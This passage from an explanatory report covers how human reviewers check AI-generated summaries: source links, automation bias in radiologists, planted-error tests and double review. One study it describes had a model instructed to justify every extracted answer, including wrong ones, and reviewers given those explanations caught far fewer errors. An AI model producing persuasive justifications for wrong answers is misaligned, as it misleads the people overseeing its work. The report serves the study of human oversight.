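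When the summary contained a relevant hallucination, 12.5% of answers were correct without the links and 70% with them. For summaries that experts had verified, the figures were 75% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. The links also made people significantly faster. However, the questions directed people to the hallucinated details, whereas an ordinary reviewer has to decide where to look. The notes were only about 300 words long.

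Links can be wrong too. Physicians found 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. They typically took 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct one summary of about 150 words and its links.

Irons and colleagues compared three kinds of help. They gave 162 people answers that a model had supposedly extracted from popular science articles, about 30% of which the researchers had made wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third against a model's explanation of why the answer was right. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages, on the assumption that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

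| Help | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments correct | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The small differences in overall accuracy could be chance, but the groups differed greatly in the errors they caught. People with explanations accepted nearly every answer, and accepting every answer is right 70% of the time. They were as confident in their judgments as the other groups. The explanations came from a model instructed to justify each answer, so neutral explanations might do less harm. Even so, a system that shows examiners a checking model's verdict should also show the passage it is based on.

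For lists and summaries of findings, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than those given explanations, but not significantly more accurate than those given three paragraphs. However, everyone in the study was judging existing answers, and Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people using selected passages worked faster but missed more key information.

The layout of the evidence may also affect how well people check summaries. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026), people did better with an interface that arranged the sources and claims spatially than with ordinary citations and a panel of source text.

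Links are useful only if people open them. Dataconomy's *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources* (2025) reports an experiment in which people given an AI summary with web links had little motivation to read the original pages. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 participants clicked slightly fewer search results when summaries were available. Neither group had the job of checking the text, so professional reviewers may be more diligent.

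### Expert reviewers

Expertise reduces the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists had to make a judgment about an image, whereas an examiner checking a summary can open page 88 and see the word "possible" without any medical training.

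There is less evidence that experts with source links work faster without losing accuracy. The heart-failure pilot found no significant difference in speed or accuracy, and the summaries that saved time in the asylum pilot had no source links. Specialists in the asylum pilot did catch the faulty summaries before caseworkers saw them, which is evidence for human review. A human reviewer can also do things that a checking program usually can't, such as calling the doctor to ask whether the limit was 10 pounds or 40.

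### Testing the reviewer along with the system

An office can estimate how many errors will remain after review by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer misses. An acceptance test of the summaries alone does not measure this, and checking the errors that a reviewer reports shows only how many of them are real. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports both kinds of check for a program that looks for mistakes in research papers. People confirmed 83.2% of the mistakes the program reported, but it found only 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted.

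For the claim files, the office could take summaries that examiners have carefully verified, then insert an unsupported statement in some, remove a hedge from others and delete an important fact from others still. It should mix these with unaltered summaries, because reviewers also raise false alarms. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts examined a sample of the passages that paid online workers had marked as errors and found no error in slightly over half.

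Suppose the office plants 20 errors of each kind, and the reviewers catch these:

| Planted error | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Dropped hedge | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Omission | 4 of 20 | 20% |

The reviewers caught 50% of the errors overall, but the mix of real errors may be different. If 60% are omissions and 20% are of each other kind, the reviewers would catch 38% (0.2 × 85% + 0.2 × 45% + 0.6 × 20%). The rate for each kind is also rough because it is based on 20 errors.

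Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers with planted errors and found that omissions were the hardest to catch. The best system caught 71 of 100 errors in psychology papers, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. An office could use several programs to help its reviewers, but the programs might all miss the same omissions.

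The test should resemble ordinary work. Reviewers may be more alert when they know that errors are present, and the study by Irons and colleagues and the mammogram experiment both used far more errors than a good system would produce. The office should therefore plant few errors and not tell reviewers which files contain them. It should also keep altered summaries out of real decisions, for example by using closed cases.

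Timing the reviews shows whether reviewers have enough time to do what the office expects. Software can record how long an examiner spends on each summary and which source pages she opens. An examiner who approves a summary in 40 seconds without opening the file has not checked it, but a long review does not prove that she was careful. The office can give examiners similar files with different time limits and compare how many planted errors they catch. It should also have some examiners work from the file alone, because a summary that saves time but leads to worse decisions may not be worth using.

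Some health care providers already review samples. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a tool that drafted 7,545 notes over two months, and physicians evaluated 356 of them for omissions, hallucinations and other errors. The project also tracked how much of each note physicians edited. This is easy to measure but hard to interpret, since a physician may leave a note unchanged because it is accurate or because she did not read it closely. In the study planned in *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician will complete an error form for every document. The form has a separate category for omissions, which at least makes the physician consider what might be missing.

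A second examiner can also reread a random sample of the files in full, without seeing the first examiner's corrections. Suppose the first examiner found 30 errors in the summaries of these files, the second found 24, and 18 were the same. The first examiner caught 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If she caught the same share of all errors, the total is about 30 / 0.75 = 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the two examiners miss errors independently, and if both tend to overlook the same omissions, more than four remain. The second examiner should read the file and list the important facts before she opens the summary, so that the summary does not influence what she looks for.
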